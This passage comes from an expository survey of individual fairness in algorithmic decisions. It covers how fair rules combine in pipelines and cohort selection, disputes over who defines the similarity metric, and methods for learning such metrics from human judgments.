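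Most banks want their loans repaid, so they have no reason to scramble a good score. But Dwork and colleagues wanted a definition that restrains a decision maker nobody trusts, and such a decision maker may be willing to lose money to cause harm.

Adding group fairness criteria helps in some cases. Räz notes that a shift may violate statistical parity, and Fleisher recommends using individual fairness together with group criteria. But refusing everyone satisfies parity. In the fold example, the manipulation would look like an improvement under parity, because both groups end up with an average chance of 40%.

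Räz also considers requiring a rule to preserve the order of the original scores. This would rule out reflections and folds but still allow shifts, as well as contractions that create ties without reversing anyone's rank. The requirement also makes sense only if the outcomes have an order, which many don't.

Räz proposes a more general standard, "Leibniz fairness", which requires working out the right probabilities for every individual, taking into account everything that matters morally. This would leave a manipulator no freedom. But Räz presents it as an ideal to approximate. It provides no test for an existing rule, and the probabilities must all be worked out again whenever a new person arrives. Räz also examines manipulation through the choice of metric, but the examples above work even if the metric is beyond dispute.

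### Fair rules that are unfair together

Rules that are each individually fair can be unfair in combination when they act on the same people, even if nobody manipulates them. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) examine this problem in *Fairness Under Composition*. Suppose two banks each approve Dana with probability 0.5 and Emil with probability 0.01, and the distance between Dana and Emil is 0.49. Each bank satisfies the condition, but Dana and Emil care about getting a loan from either bank. If the banks decide independently, Dana's chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and Emil's is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The difference is now about 0.73, which exceeds the distance between them.

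In general, if both banks approve one person with probability p and another with a lower probability q, their chances of getting at least one approval from two applications differ by (p − q)(2 − p − q). This exceeds p − q whenever p + q is less than 1. With enough banks the gap shrinks again, because both chances approach 1. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, the gap peaks at about 0.60 with three banks and stays above the permitted 0.4 until there are nine. Dwork and Ilvento expect students to apply to perhaps five or ten colleges, so the problem arises at realistic numbers of applications.

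Dwork and Ilvento also show that the combined result is fair if two fair banks each give every applicant at least an even chance of approval. An applicant's chance of being turned down by both is the product of two rejection probabilities, neither above ½, so a difference between two applicants in either probability changes the product by at most half that difference. Because each bank is fair, each difference is within the permitted distance, and so is the sum of the two halves. They extend this to larger systems by treating several banks as one, as long as each such cluster is fair and gives everyone at least an even chance.

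All this assumes that everyone applies to the same colleges. Suppose two students are identical, so the distance between them is 0, but only one can afford a second application fee. If each college independently admits either student with probability 0.5, the student who applies to two colleges has a 0.75 chance of a place somewhere and the other has a 0.5 chance, even though each college treats them equally.

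When people need several approvals at once, the gap between their chances can widen if those chances are high. If two people have chances of 0.9 and 0.5 of getting each of two independent approvals, their chances of getting both are 0.81 and 0.25, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.56. The approvals may also concern different matters, such as admission and financial aid. Dwork and Ilvento describe ten equally able students whom a university admits. Two can pay for themselves, five need a quarter of the tuition fee and three need all of it. The aid office gives everyone the same chance p of a full grant, which it considers fair. The two who can pay will certainly attend, while each of the other eight attends only with probability p. If academic ability should decide who gets to study, the system as a whole is unfair even though both offices treated all ten alike.

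### Decisions that compete for the same person

Rules that are each fair can also interfere when they have unrelated purposes. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement. An employer bids to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified users with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids to reach the first user with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, which is fair given their shopping habits, and outbids the employer whenever both bid. The first user then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even though they are at distance 0 as job candidates and the condition therefore requires equal probabilities.

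Changing how the page chooses between bids doesn't remove the danger. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any way of choosing, and any two tasks whose metrics contain distances strictly between 0 and 1, there are two individually fair rules that become unfair when they compete. They think this happens often in practice, and cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertising meant to be neutral between men and women can reach them unequally because other advertisers bid more for some groups. An employer could also exploit the effect. To keep women from seeing an advertisement for a technical job, it could bid aggressively to show them one for a single opening in team management.

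Group criteria can miss this kind of unfairness. Suppose sellers of household goods outbid an employer for new mothers, so the employer's advertisements reach too few women. The employer then bids more for all women, until men and women see its advertisements at equal rates. But it still loses the auctions for mothers, so the extra advertisements go to women without small children. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal this gap.

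Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, removes the competition by having the page draw one advertiser at random, with the same probabilities for every user, and apply only that advertiser's rule. If each advertiser has an even chance of being drawn, both users see the job advertisement with probability 0.4. The method works whenever each rule is fair by itself, because it multiplies every user's chance of seeing a given advertisement by the same number. The advertisers don't have to coordinate. However, the advertising space is empty more often. The second user would have seen some advertisement 82% of the time under competitive bidding, but now sees one only 45% of the time.

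### Choosing a fixed number of people

Choosing exactly k people is harder than judging each person alone, because every acceptance uses up a place. Suppose a firm has one job and three equally good candidates. It interviews them in order, accepts each of the first two with probability 0.5 if the job is still open, and takes the third if it has rejected both. The first candidate gets the job with probability 0.5 and the other two with probability 0.25 each. Friends of current employees often hear about a job earliest, so the interview order can favour them.

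The firm might instead make a separate random draw for every candidate and start over until exactly k succeed. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, point out that this can fail badly. Suppose there are two places, two candidates whom the firm's rule accepts with probability 1, and several whom it accepts with probability 0.9. Exactly two candidates can succeed only if everyone in the second group is rejected, so a difference of 0.1 in acceptance probability becomes a difference of 1.

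Dwork and Ilvento give two procedures that turn an individually fair rule into a fair choice of k people:

- PermuteThenClassify puts the candidates in random order and applies the rule to each in turn. It stops when all places are full, or accepts everyone who is left once there are only as many candidates as places. This works with any individually fair rule. Every possible order has a counterpart in which candidates x and y have swapped positions, and x's chance in one differs from y's chance in the other by no more than the original rule's chances for them do.
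- WeightedSampling gives each possible set of k people a probability proportional to the sum of its members' chances under the rule. It requires that all candidates' chances add up to at least 1. Without this requirement, someone with a chance of 0.001 among people with no chance at all would be sure of a place, because only the sets that include this person would have any weight. The number of possible sets also grows very quickly, so the method can be slow.

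Both procedures are fair, but neither is designed to find the best cohort. *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection* (Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues, 2020) proves that the clipped linear lottery from the previous section does so when a candidate's score, the chance of selection under the original rule, also measures the candidate's value. In this case the lottery shifts the scores without rescaling them, so the differences between candidates never grow. The firm can therefore rely on the fairness of the original rule and doesn't need to know the metric.

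The firm must still turn these probabilities into exactly k acceptances. It takes the candidates two at a time, with chances a and b. If a + b is at most 1, one candidate receives the whole sum and the other drops to 0. Otherwise, one rises to 1 and the other is left with a + b − 1. The firm chooses who gains at random, with odds that keep each person's average chance the same, and repeats this until every chance is 0 or 1.

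The table compares the methods for two places and three candidates with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The last column gives the average total score of the two people chosen.

| Method | Chance of each 0.5 candidate | Chance of the candidate with 1 | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| WeightedSampling | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| PermuteThenClassify | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.46 |
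| Clipped linear lottery | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Dwork and Ilvento expected WeightedSampling to produce better cohorts than PermuteThenClassify, but here it does worse. Even under the best lottery, the average total score of the selected candidates can fall when a candidate improves. With two places and scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, that average is about 1.32. If the weakest candidate improves to 0.3, it falls to about 1.30, because the fairness condition entitles the improved candidate to a larger share of the places.

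Fairness is harder if the firm has to answer each candidate on the spot. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no procedure is fair when the firm doesn't know how many people will apply and someone else controls the order. If only k people came, the firm would have to take all of them to fill its k places. Since it can't know whether more will come, it must always accept the first k, and anyone later has no chance, however similar they are to those accepted. If the firm knows the number in advance, it can draw the winning positions beforehand, but this is a plain lottery.

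Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the impossibility by letting the firm reject some people immediately and keep others on hold until the end. Their procedure groups scores into bands of width ε. For 20 places and ε = 0.01, the firm keeps at most about 140 people on hold, and the differences between candidates' chances exceed the permitted distance by at most one percentage point. The guarantee on quality is looser, since the average total score may fall up to 4.2 short of the best achievable, and the total can't exceed 20.

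Quotas can make fairness impossible even when the decision-maker sees all the applicants at once. Suppose a college has 20 places and needs half of its students to pay full fees. Ten applicants can pay and 50 can't, and for each applicant who can pay there are five equally able ones who can't. The college must admit all ten who can pay, which leaves ten places for the other 50. Some of them therefore have at most a one-in-five chance, while an equally able applicant who can pay is certain of a place.

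### Fair teams and unfair promotions

Many decisions come in stages, and later stages often compare people only with those who remain. For example, a company may choose a team fairly and then promote its best member. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan show that such a pipeline can be arbitrarily unfair, even with only two stages that each look fair on their own. Suppose a company divides the whole population into teams and hires one at random, so everyone has the same chance of a job. It then gives every member of the hired team a bonus if that team is one particular team, and gives no bonuses otherwise. Members of the same team are treated equally, but two identical people on different teams can have completely different prospects.

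Ordinary pay policies produce milder versions of this. In one of their examples, each of two five-person teams divides a fixed bonus pool of 100 so that the best members get as much as possible, while no two members' shares differ by more than their qualifications allow. An alternative policy gives every member of a team the same bonus, based on the team's average qualification. Two members of each team receive the following amounts:

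| | Team | Qualification | Share of fixed pool | Equal bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.8 | 35 | 60 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.7 | 25 | 60 |
| Frank | 2 | 0.8 | 57 | 40 |
| George | 2 | 0.6 | 36 | 40 |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice shares the top of the pool with an equally strong colleague and Frank doesn't. George is less qualified than Bob but gets more. Under the equal bonus, the advantage switches to Alice's team.

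An employer can harm minority employees through team assignments, either deliberately or while trying to help. If it puts talented minority employees on the same team so that they can support each other, they compete with each other for promotion. If it spreads them out so that each is the strongest member of a weak team, they do badly under the equal bonus. A malicious employer can pair nearly every minority employee with a slightly stronger colleague, so that minority employees are seldom the best on their team. An auditor who checks only whether teams have similar average quality won't notice. Bad intent would also be hard to prove, since the first two practices have respectable explanations.

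Checking the whole pipeline would catch much of this, but it would also tie the employer to one pay policy for years. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan instead design the hiring stage to remain fair under a family of later policies. The employer only has to declare how much these policies may depend on a team's make-up. Similar people must then have similar chances of joining teams on which they would be treated similarly. If pay doesn't depend on a person's teammates at all, any individually fair hiring rule is enough.

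In a more realistic family of policies, replacing one member of a team with a similar person barely changes what that position earns. For these policies, it is enough for the hiring rule to be monotonic, meaning that if y is at least as likely to be hired as x, replacing x with y never makes a team less likely to be chosen. PermuteThenClassify and WeightedSampling both have this property.

Under this guarantee, anyone who isn't hired counts as having received nothing, which can hide large differences among those who are hired. Suppose a company hires each of two similar people with probability 0.1, and would then promote one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Their overall chances of promotion are 0.09 and 0.01, which satisfies the condition if the distance between the two people is 0.1. But once they are hired, their chances differ by 0.8. To protect people after hiring,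 Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan propose a variant of the failed procedure that waited for exactly k successes. The company makes a separate draw for each candidate, starts over if fewer than k succeed, and picks k of the successful candidates at random if more than k succeed. Under mild conditions, this keeps similar people's prospects similar even after hiring, and it finishes in a few rounds.

A company that needs, say, a fixed mix of senior and junior staff will find it awkward to swap individual team members freely. If pay depends only on how many people of each quality level a team contains, the company can choose the mix beforehand and then use any individually fair rule within each level. This works provided that people within a level are much more alike than people from different levels, and that the shares hired from any two levels differ by somewhat less than the distance between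 those levels. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan also find some families of pay policies for which no hiring rule is fair under every policy in the family.

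## What the similarity metric must contain

The metric determines which differences between people may affect a decision, so a dispute about whether a decision is fair often becomes a dispute about the metric. Dwork and colleagues write that justifying the assumption that a metric is available is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Dwork and Ilvento call the need for a metric the main practical barrier to using individual fairness.

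### Who sets the metric and what it stands for

Dwork and colleagues want a separate metric for each task, since two people may be alike as borrowers but not as candidates for a nursing job. Ideally the metric expresses the ground truth about how alike two people are for the task. If nobody knows the ground truth, it may express the best approximation that society can agree on. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organization to propose it. Citing the philosopher John Rawls, they also want it to be public, so that people can criticize and refine it. In *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, Cerbone (2021) explains the connection to Rawls by saying that people who agree on a metric, knowing that it will apply to everyone, including themselves, have at least a provisional reason to accept its results.

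The metric doesn't determine which people get which outcomes. Two lenders can use the same metric for creditworthiness and both satisfy the fairness condition, even if one aims a product at people with good credit and the other at people with poor credit.

Dwork and colleagues argue that many organizations already use metrics, although they seldom publish them. A credit score is one example. US scores commonly run from 300 to 850, so a regulator could define the distance between two applicants as the gap between their scores divided by 550. Applicants with scores of 680 and 735 would then be 0.1 apart. Dwork and colleagues point out that a score on a single scale looks like a measure of quality as well as similarity. With a metric built from many attributes, two people can be far apart without either being better.

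Colleges that combine grades with scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, also use a metric. Some add points to the scores of students from disadvantaged groups. A 150-point bonus puts a student who scored 1250 level with a student from another group who scored 1400, but it doesn't change the distance between two students who both receive it. Dwork and colleagues connect such adjustments with one philosophy behind affirmative action, which holds that scores don't reflect potential that students lacked the resources to develop. On this view, the strongest students in a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest students in other groups, even if they score lower.

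Their third example is AALIM, a cardiology research project that helps a doctor diagnose a patient by finding earlier patients with similar heart sounds, ultrasound videos, ECGs and medical reports, and collecting what other doctors concluded about them. Dwork and colleagues hoped this work could lead to a metric for health insurance, but conceded that it didn't yet supply one. Fleisher doubts it would be the right metric, because a diagnostic system is unlikely to contain the necessary moral judgments. For example, two patients may have the same heart disease, one from smoking and the other from an inherited defect. A doctor may have good reason to treat them alike, but people disagree about whether an insurer may charge the smoker more.

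Dwork and colleagues also consider letting users of an online service pick from a menu of metrics, each protecting different attributes. They leave open whether this makes sense. If Ana's metric ignores age and Ben's doesn't, it isn't clear which metric should limit how differently the service treats them.

### How far the metric decides the result

In the earlier example with three loan applicants, the bank wanted to approve x and y and refuse z, and it chose the fair rule with the lowest loss. The table keeps the bank's preferences fixed and changes only the metric.

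| Metric | p_x | p_y | p_z | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Original distances (0.1, 0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Original distances doubled | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| All distances 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If all distances are 0, only constant rules satisfy the condition, so the bank must give everyone the same chance, however good or bad their prospects. If all distances are 1, the fairness condition doesn't change what the bank does.

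Räz shows how easily a metric can end up permitting every decision rule. The discrete metric puts two people at distance 0 if their data are identical and at distance 1 otherwise. If the bank's data include something unique to each applicant, such as fingerprints or a complete DNA sequence, every pair of applicants is at distance 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so every rule passes, including one that refuses all minority applicants.

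Räz's proof requires a treatment distance that can't exceed 1, so it doesn't cover the relative distance. Under the relative distance, if two people are at distance 1, no outcome may be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely for one as for the other, so the bank couldn't give one applicant a 90% chance and the other a 30% chance. The relative condition would rule nothing out only if the distances were infinite.

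Very sparse data cause a different problem. If the bank records a single yes-or-no field, the discrete metric requires equal treatment for everyone with the same entry and allows any difference between the two groups. If that field is race, the bank can lend only to white applicants and still satisfy the condition. Dwork and Ilvento note that metrics with only the values 0 and 1 can still contain significant information about which people are equivalent. For example, a metric that put the minority engineer and the majority financier at distance 0 would protect the engineer, regardless of the distances between other pairs.

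An obvious fix is to base the metric on something relevant, such as each applicant's chance of repaying. Räz examines a version called absolute individual fairness, which requires equal treatment only for people with exactly the same chance. As the bank records more about each applicant, it is likely to find fewer exact ties, so the requirement tends to weaken. A graded metric avoids this problem because it can put applicants with a 70% and a 71% chance of repaying 0.01 apart. But whoever builds it must still choose how much weight to give the details that distinguish individuals, and giving them enough weight permits almost any rule. Someone could even start with a favoured rule and choose distances that it satisfies.

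### The qualities that matter and the data that stand in for them

Even people who build a metric in good faith can't observe most of the relevant qualities. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates the "construct space", which contains the qualities that ought to drive a decision, from the "observed space", which contains the data. A college might care about grit, the perseverance that helps students finish a degree, but have only a questionnaire in which applicants describe themselves. An employer might care how well applicants know the job but have only their years of experience. Each space has its own distances between people, and fairness depends on those in the construct space.

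If the observed distance d̂ never differs from the true distance d by more than δ, the error carries over directly. A rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition for the observed distance also satisfies

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d̂(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) + δ.

With δ = 0.01, the rule is fair to within one percentage point. Friedler and colleagues call the assumption that the error is this small "what you see is what you get". They prove a similar guarantee for their own version of individual fairness and argue that nobody can guarantee fairness without this assumption.

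Friedler and colleagues think that standard statistical methods can deal with random errors. They worry more about structural bias, which distorts distances between groups more than distances within them. For example, they cite research showing that verbal SAT questions functioned differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on how well the scores measure those students' ability.

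Suppose a test understates the ability of every minority applicant by the equivalent of 0.15. Distances within each group are still correct. But a minority applicant and an equally able majority applicant appear to be 0.15 apart, so the college may give one of them a chance of admission 15 percentage points lower. If a minority applicant is better than a majority applicant by 0.15, they appear identical, so the college must treat them identically.

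Adding the equivalent of 0.15 to the minority's scores would correct both errors. But nobody can determine the right correction from the scores alone, because a group's lower average may come from a bad test, worse schooling, or both. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes the same problem with crime data. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same offence, the records can show more reoffending in that group even when both groups reoffend equally often. The paper concludes that anyone reasoning about discrimination in such a case must assume something about the true rates, because they typically can't be measured.

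One possible assumption is that the data are accurate. The main alternative, which Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal", is that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a gap between the groups' scores reflects faulty measurement. It can also be read as a moral claim that the groups may really differ, but for reasons outside their members' control that the college should disregard.

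The moral reading raises the question of when in a person's life the college should compare people. Friedler and colleagues describe a college that could look for ability at the time of application, potential at birth, or the ability applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a separate "potential space". It attributes differences in adult ability between groups with equal potential to "life bias", meaning unfair treatment earlier in their lives. Even if a test measured current ability perfectly, people could still disagree about whether the college should base its metric on it.

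In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) approach the problem with methods that social scientists use to check their measurements. One of their cases concerns American programs that give extra care to patients with complex health problems. Many hospitals use a model that predicts future costs to choose patients for these programs, on the assumption that the neediest patients cost the most. But Black patients had had less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. In a study that Jacobs and Wallach report, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black. A similarity metric based on costs would have the same flaw. It could place a Black patient far from an equally sick white patient, and a hospital could then admit only the white patient and still satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

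Several checks that Jacobs and Wallach recommend would be useful for a metric. The simplest is to measure the same people again. They cite Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A metric based on such scores, with 100 points counting as a distance of 1, would put Clifford 0.9 away from himself a year earlier. Another check is to compare a new measure with established ones, although agreement between them is misleading if they share a flaw. Scores that predict crime from arrest records will tend to agree with one another whether or not arrests reflect crimes.

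These checks assume that people agree on what they are trying to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue that similarity between people is "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes incompatible ways. They therefore object to Dwork and colleagues' description of the fallback metric as "agreed upon by society", because the phrase obscures how hard it is to choose one understanding and test it. The criticism seems fair, even though Dwork and colleagues are open about the difficulty of finding a metric. Publishing a metric lets people see what they disagree about but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach add that when specialists conduct disputes about values in mathematical terms, those disputes become less accessible to the people they affect.

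### The charge of circularity

Fleisher uses the dependence on values to object to individual fairness as a definition. In the example, two universities use an algorithm to pick students who are likely to succeed. The first trains it on past decisions that favoured white applicants, and the algorithm learns to favour them too. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university holds Black students back. The second university practises affirmative action and adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores, partly because the test may be biased and partly because these applicants have less access to test preparation. Under its metric, a white applicant who scored 1400 is similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

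Both universities take race into account, and each can produce a metric under which its algorithm treats similar people similarly. Fleisher thinks the first university's practice is clearly worse, even for someone who opposes affirmative action. But the Lipschitz condition does not distinguish the two. Anyone who rejects the first metric must already have judged that a university may not count the effects of its own racism as a difference between applicants. The case also shows that "ground truth" is ambiguous. If it means the likelihood of success at that university, the discriminatory metric may be more accurate.

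Critics have long complained that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is empty unless someone specifies what makes cases alike. Fleisher traces this complaint in contemporary philosophy at least as far back as Frankena's 1966 lecture *Some Beliefs About Justice*. Westen, a legal scholar, argues that the maxim has no content until someone adds outside values that determine which people are alike, and that the principle of equality is superfluous once those values are in place. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the maxim a "largely useless tautology" without a substantive test of likeness. In the courtroom disputes that interest him, the parties are usually arguing about whether two cases are alike.

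The first half of Westen's argument applies to individual fairness, which doesn't specify which differences between people matter. The second half is less convincing here. Suppose a regulator has decided how far apart Ana and Ben are. That distance alone doesn't determine either one's chance of a loan, but the Lipschitz condition adds a requirement that isn't in the metric, that the treatment of one limits the treatment of the other. Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle of equality is a tautology, but distinguishes it from a principle that isn't, under which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat an equal the same way. Individual fairness is closer to this second principle and has a corresponding weakness, since an unjustly low chance for Ana also limits how high Ben's can be.

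Fleisher considers defending individual fairness on the grounds that a metric usefully aggregates moral judgments people have already made. This defense no longer claims that individual fairness defines fairness, only that the metric has a practical use. A panel can't compare every pair of loan applicants, but it can settle general questions, such as how much a missed payment should count and whether a postal code should count at all. A metric built from its answers gives a distance for every pair, and the Lipschitz condition identifies the pairs that a bank has treated too differently. The triangle inequality also has consequences that nobody on the panel stated, because the distances from one applicant to two others limit the distance between those two. If the panel finds such a limit unacceptable, it has learned that its judgments conflict.

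This seems a good answer to the charge that the framework is useless. A published metric would also have exposed the first university, which would have had to state that it counts a Black and a white applicant with the same record as different. The aggregated judgments can still be biased, and Fleisher adds that the reply works only if the judgments together form a metric.

### Values without a common scale

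Fleisher argues that for many tasks they don't fit together, because some moral values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one off against another. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of the options. Fleisher imagines Adele, who can't decide between working for a charity and becoming a professor. Someone offers her twenty dollars to take the professorship, and she still can't decide. If the two jobs had been equal in value to her, the money should have broken the tie.

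In the admissions version, two applicants, Bridget and Claire, both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, while Claire has won science competitions, and the committee can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee prefers Claire with 1320 to Claire with 1300, but it still can't decide between her and Bridget, which is reasonable.

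No single score can represent these preferences. If Bridget's score equals the old Claire's and also equals the new Claire's, the two Claires must have equal scores, yet the committee prefers one to the other. Fleisher argues that a similarity metric fails in much the same way. Write B for Bridget, C for Claire and C+ for Claire with the extra 20 points. Since the committee can't decide between Bridget and either Claire, Fleisher sets d(B, C) and d(B, C+) at approximately 0. The extra points make a small but real difference, so d(C, C+) must be much larger. But the triangle inequality requires

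d(C, C+) ≤ d(C, B) + d(B, C+),

and the right-hand side is approximately 0.

The weak step is the assumption that two people are similar if it is hard to choose between them. Bridget and Claire may be hard to compare because they are so different. As Dwork and colleagues observed about credit scores, a metric over several attributes needn't measure quality. A metric could put Bridget 0.30 from the old Claire and 0.31 from the new one, with the two Claires 0.02 apart. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality without implying that either applicant is better.

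Fleisher could answer that the purpose of the distance is to limit differences in treatment. A distance of 0.30 would let the college give Claire a 65% chance of admission and Bridget 35%, although the committee has no reason to prefer Claire. Anyone who finds this unfair has to put Bridget close to both Claires. If those distances are exactly 0, both Claires must have the same chance as Bridget, and therefore as each other, so the college can't reward the improvement even if the definition of the metric drops the triangle inequality.

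Very small distances avoid this result. If Bridget is 0.01 from each Claire and the Claires are 0.02 apart, the college could give the old Claire a 49% chance, Bridget 50% and the new Claire 51%. Fleisher rules this out by insisting that the two Claires be much farther from each other than either is from Bridget, since otherwise the new Claire wouldn't so obviously be the better applicant. But she is obviously better because the rest of her record hasn't changed, and that doesn't make the difference large. Twenty extra points on the SAT might well justify only a slight advantage.

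The example doesn't prove that a metric is impossible, but Fleisher's more general point still holds. Whether the committee sets the distance between Bridget and Claire at 0.01 or 0.30, it decides how much the difference between charity work and science prizes may affect someone's chances. If the underlying values have no common measure, no number is correct. Fleisher makes the same objection to a method by Bechavod, Jung and Wu that drops the triangle inequality but still assigns a number to each pair. When values have no common measure, a public body can adopt and defend a metric as a reasonable policy, but not as a measurement of ground truth.

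Fleisher suggests a partial order as a possible alternative to numerical distances. This is a ranking of which pairs of people are more similar than others, and it may leave some comparisons open. Räz, who doubts that distances are what matters for fairness, also mentions partial orders as a way to make room for incommensurable outcomes. But a ranking limits treatment less tightly than a metric. It might require a college to treat the two Claires at least as similarly as Claire and someone with a much weaker record, but it couldn't limit how differently the college treats either pair. Fleisher also thinks that the ranking would have to place Bridget and both Claires in a tie, which hides that the new Claire is a better applicant than the old one.

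*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) replaces the metric with a graph that links people who should be treated similarly. It assumes that people can often say whether two individuals are similar for a task, or how suitable someone is, but struggle to express similarity as a number. They also find it easier to compare members of the same group than members of very different groups. The graph needs judgments about only a sample of pairs, so nobody has to assign a distance between Bridget and Claire. But if the committee leaves them unlinked, the graph does not directly limit how differently the college may treat them.

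## Learning the metric from human judgments

Many people could say which of two loan applicants a third one resembles more, but few could say whether two applicants are 0.10 or 0.15 apart. Researchers therefore try to build the similarity metric by asking simple questions of human arbiters, whose judgments of similarity serve as the standard. The arbiters still have to make the moral judgments behind the metric, but they make them case by case, without having to state them as rules.

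### Measuring from a few reference people

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, imagines an arbiter who is fair-minded, knows the field and has no explicit prejudices. The arbiter answers triplet questions, such as whether Ana is more similar to Ben or to Carla, and real-valued questions about how far apart two people are on a scale from 0 to 1. Real-valued answers are hard to keep consistent, so Ilvento replaces as many of those questions as possible with triplet questions.

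The method doesn't have to recover the metric exactly. If the learned distance between two applicants is too small, the bank must treat them more alike than necessary. This may cost the bank money, but its rule still satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the true metric. Only overestimates can lead the rule to violate that condition. Ilvento calls a function that never exceeds the true distance by more than α an α-submetric. A rule that is fair under the submetric is fair under the true metric to within α.

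A single reference person r, whom Ilvento calls a representative, is enough to produce underestimates. By the triangle inequality,

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)| ≤ d(x, y).

If Ana is 0.2 from r and Ben is 0.5 from r, then Ana and Ben are at least 0.3 apart. They could be as much as 0.7 apart, but 0.3 is a safe estimate. The method has four steps:

1. The arbiter answers triplet questions of the form "is r more similar to x or to y?" until all applicants stand in order of their distance from r. For 1,000 applicants, a standard sorting method needs about 9,000 answers.
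2. The arbiter gives the distance from r to the first and last person in the line. If the two distances differ by more than α, the method splits the line in half and repeats this step for each half. Otherwise, everyone in that stretch gets the first person's distance, which is too low by at most α.
3. The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from r.
4. The method repeats all this with other representatives and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. No estimate is too high by more than α, so the largest isn't either.

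For a fixed α, the number of real-valued questions per representative grows only with the logarithm of the number of people.

Using only one representative, r, can greatly underestimate the distance between two people. If both are 0.4 from r, they look identical, although they could be up to 0.8 apart. The underestimate is at most twice the distance from r to the nearer person, so the representatives should be close to as many people as possible. Ilvento proves that choosing them at random works well if people are densely packed. For example, if everyone has at least 5% of the pool within a distance of 0.02, then with 95% probability, 120 random representatives preserve at least half the distance between every pair that is 0.24 or more apart, ignoring rounding. But sorting 1,000 applicants separately for each of the 120 representatives would take over a million triplet questions. Ilvento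 describes these guarantees as conservative and suggests using the distances already known to help choose each new representative.

The bank can avoid asking about everyone by questioning arbiters about a sample and training a program to predict the rest. The program uses an applicant's data to predict whether that person lies within each of several threshold distances of each representative. The method then estimates a new applicant's distance from each representative as the value that agrees with the most predictions. Ilvento assumes that a program can learn these yes-or-no predictions, but assumes nothing else about the form of the metric. The guarantee is weaker because the Lipschitz condition is supposed to protect every pair, and the estimate may be too high for a small fraction of them.

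The basic method also requires arbiters to answer with perfect precision, never change their minds and always agree. Ilvento relaxes the first requirement by letting arbiters say a comparison is too close to call and give slightly inaccurate numbers. The learned distances become less accurate, but the number of real-valued questions no longer grows with the number of people.

### Learning how much each feature counts

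Other researchers restrict the form of the metric, which makes it easier to learn. The usual choice is a Mahalanobis distance,

d_K(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)),

where x and y list the two applicants' features as numbers and K is a square table of weights. K must be positive semidefinite, which means that the expression under the root is never negative. If K has entries only on its diagonal, the squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between features, each multiplied by its weight. The other entries let one difference offset another. For example, K can reproduce a 150-point SAT bonus, because a difference in group membership can cancel a 150-point difference in scores.

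A Mahalanobis distance can fail to capture a suitable metric when the data lack the right fields. In Dwork and colleagues' example of the two cultures, a suitable metric would put the two more talented types, the minority engineer and the majority financier, at distance 0 from each other. It would do the same for the two less talented types, the minority financier and the majority engineer. If the data contain only a field for group and a field for degree, the only Mahalanobis distance that does both puts everyone at distance 0. Someone would have to add a field that combines group and degree, which requires already knowing what the degrees indicate in each group.

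*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods for learning a Mahalanobis distance from examples that people have grouped or compared. The first, FACE, starts with groups of people who should be treated alike. Whatever differs within a group can't matter much for the decision, so FACE finds the main directions in which the members differ and ignores them when it measures distance. The second, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have labelled as comparable or not. Both are meant to be used before a separate method trains a fair model.

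Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use only triplet questions and expect arbiters to make mistakes. They assume that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is a standard way to analyze comparisons between two options. When an arbiter must say whether person i is more similar to j or to k,

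Pr(answer is k) = e^(d²(i, j)) / (e^(d²(i, j)) + e^(d²(i, k))).

Suppose a bank's data contain only missed payments and years in the current job, and the true weights are 2 and 0.25. Ben has missed one more payment than Ana but has been in his job just as long. Carla has missed as many payments as Ana but has been in her job two years longer. The squared distance from Ana is 2 × 1² = 2 for Ben and 0.25 × 2² = 1 for Carla. An arbiter calls Carla more similar to Ana with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. If Ben and Carla were equally far from Ana, the probability would be 50%.

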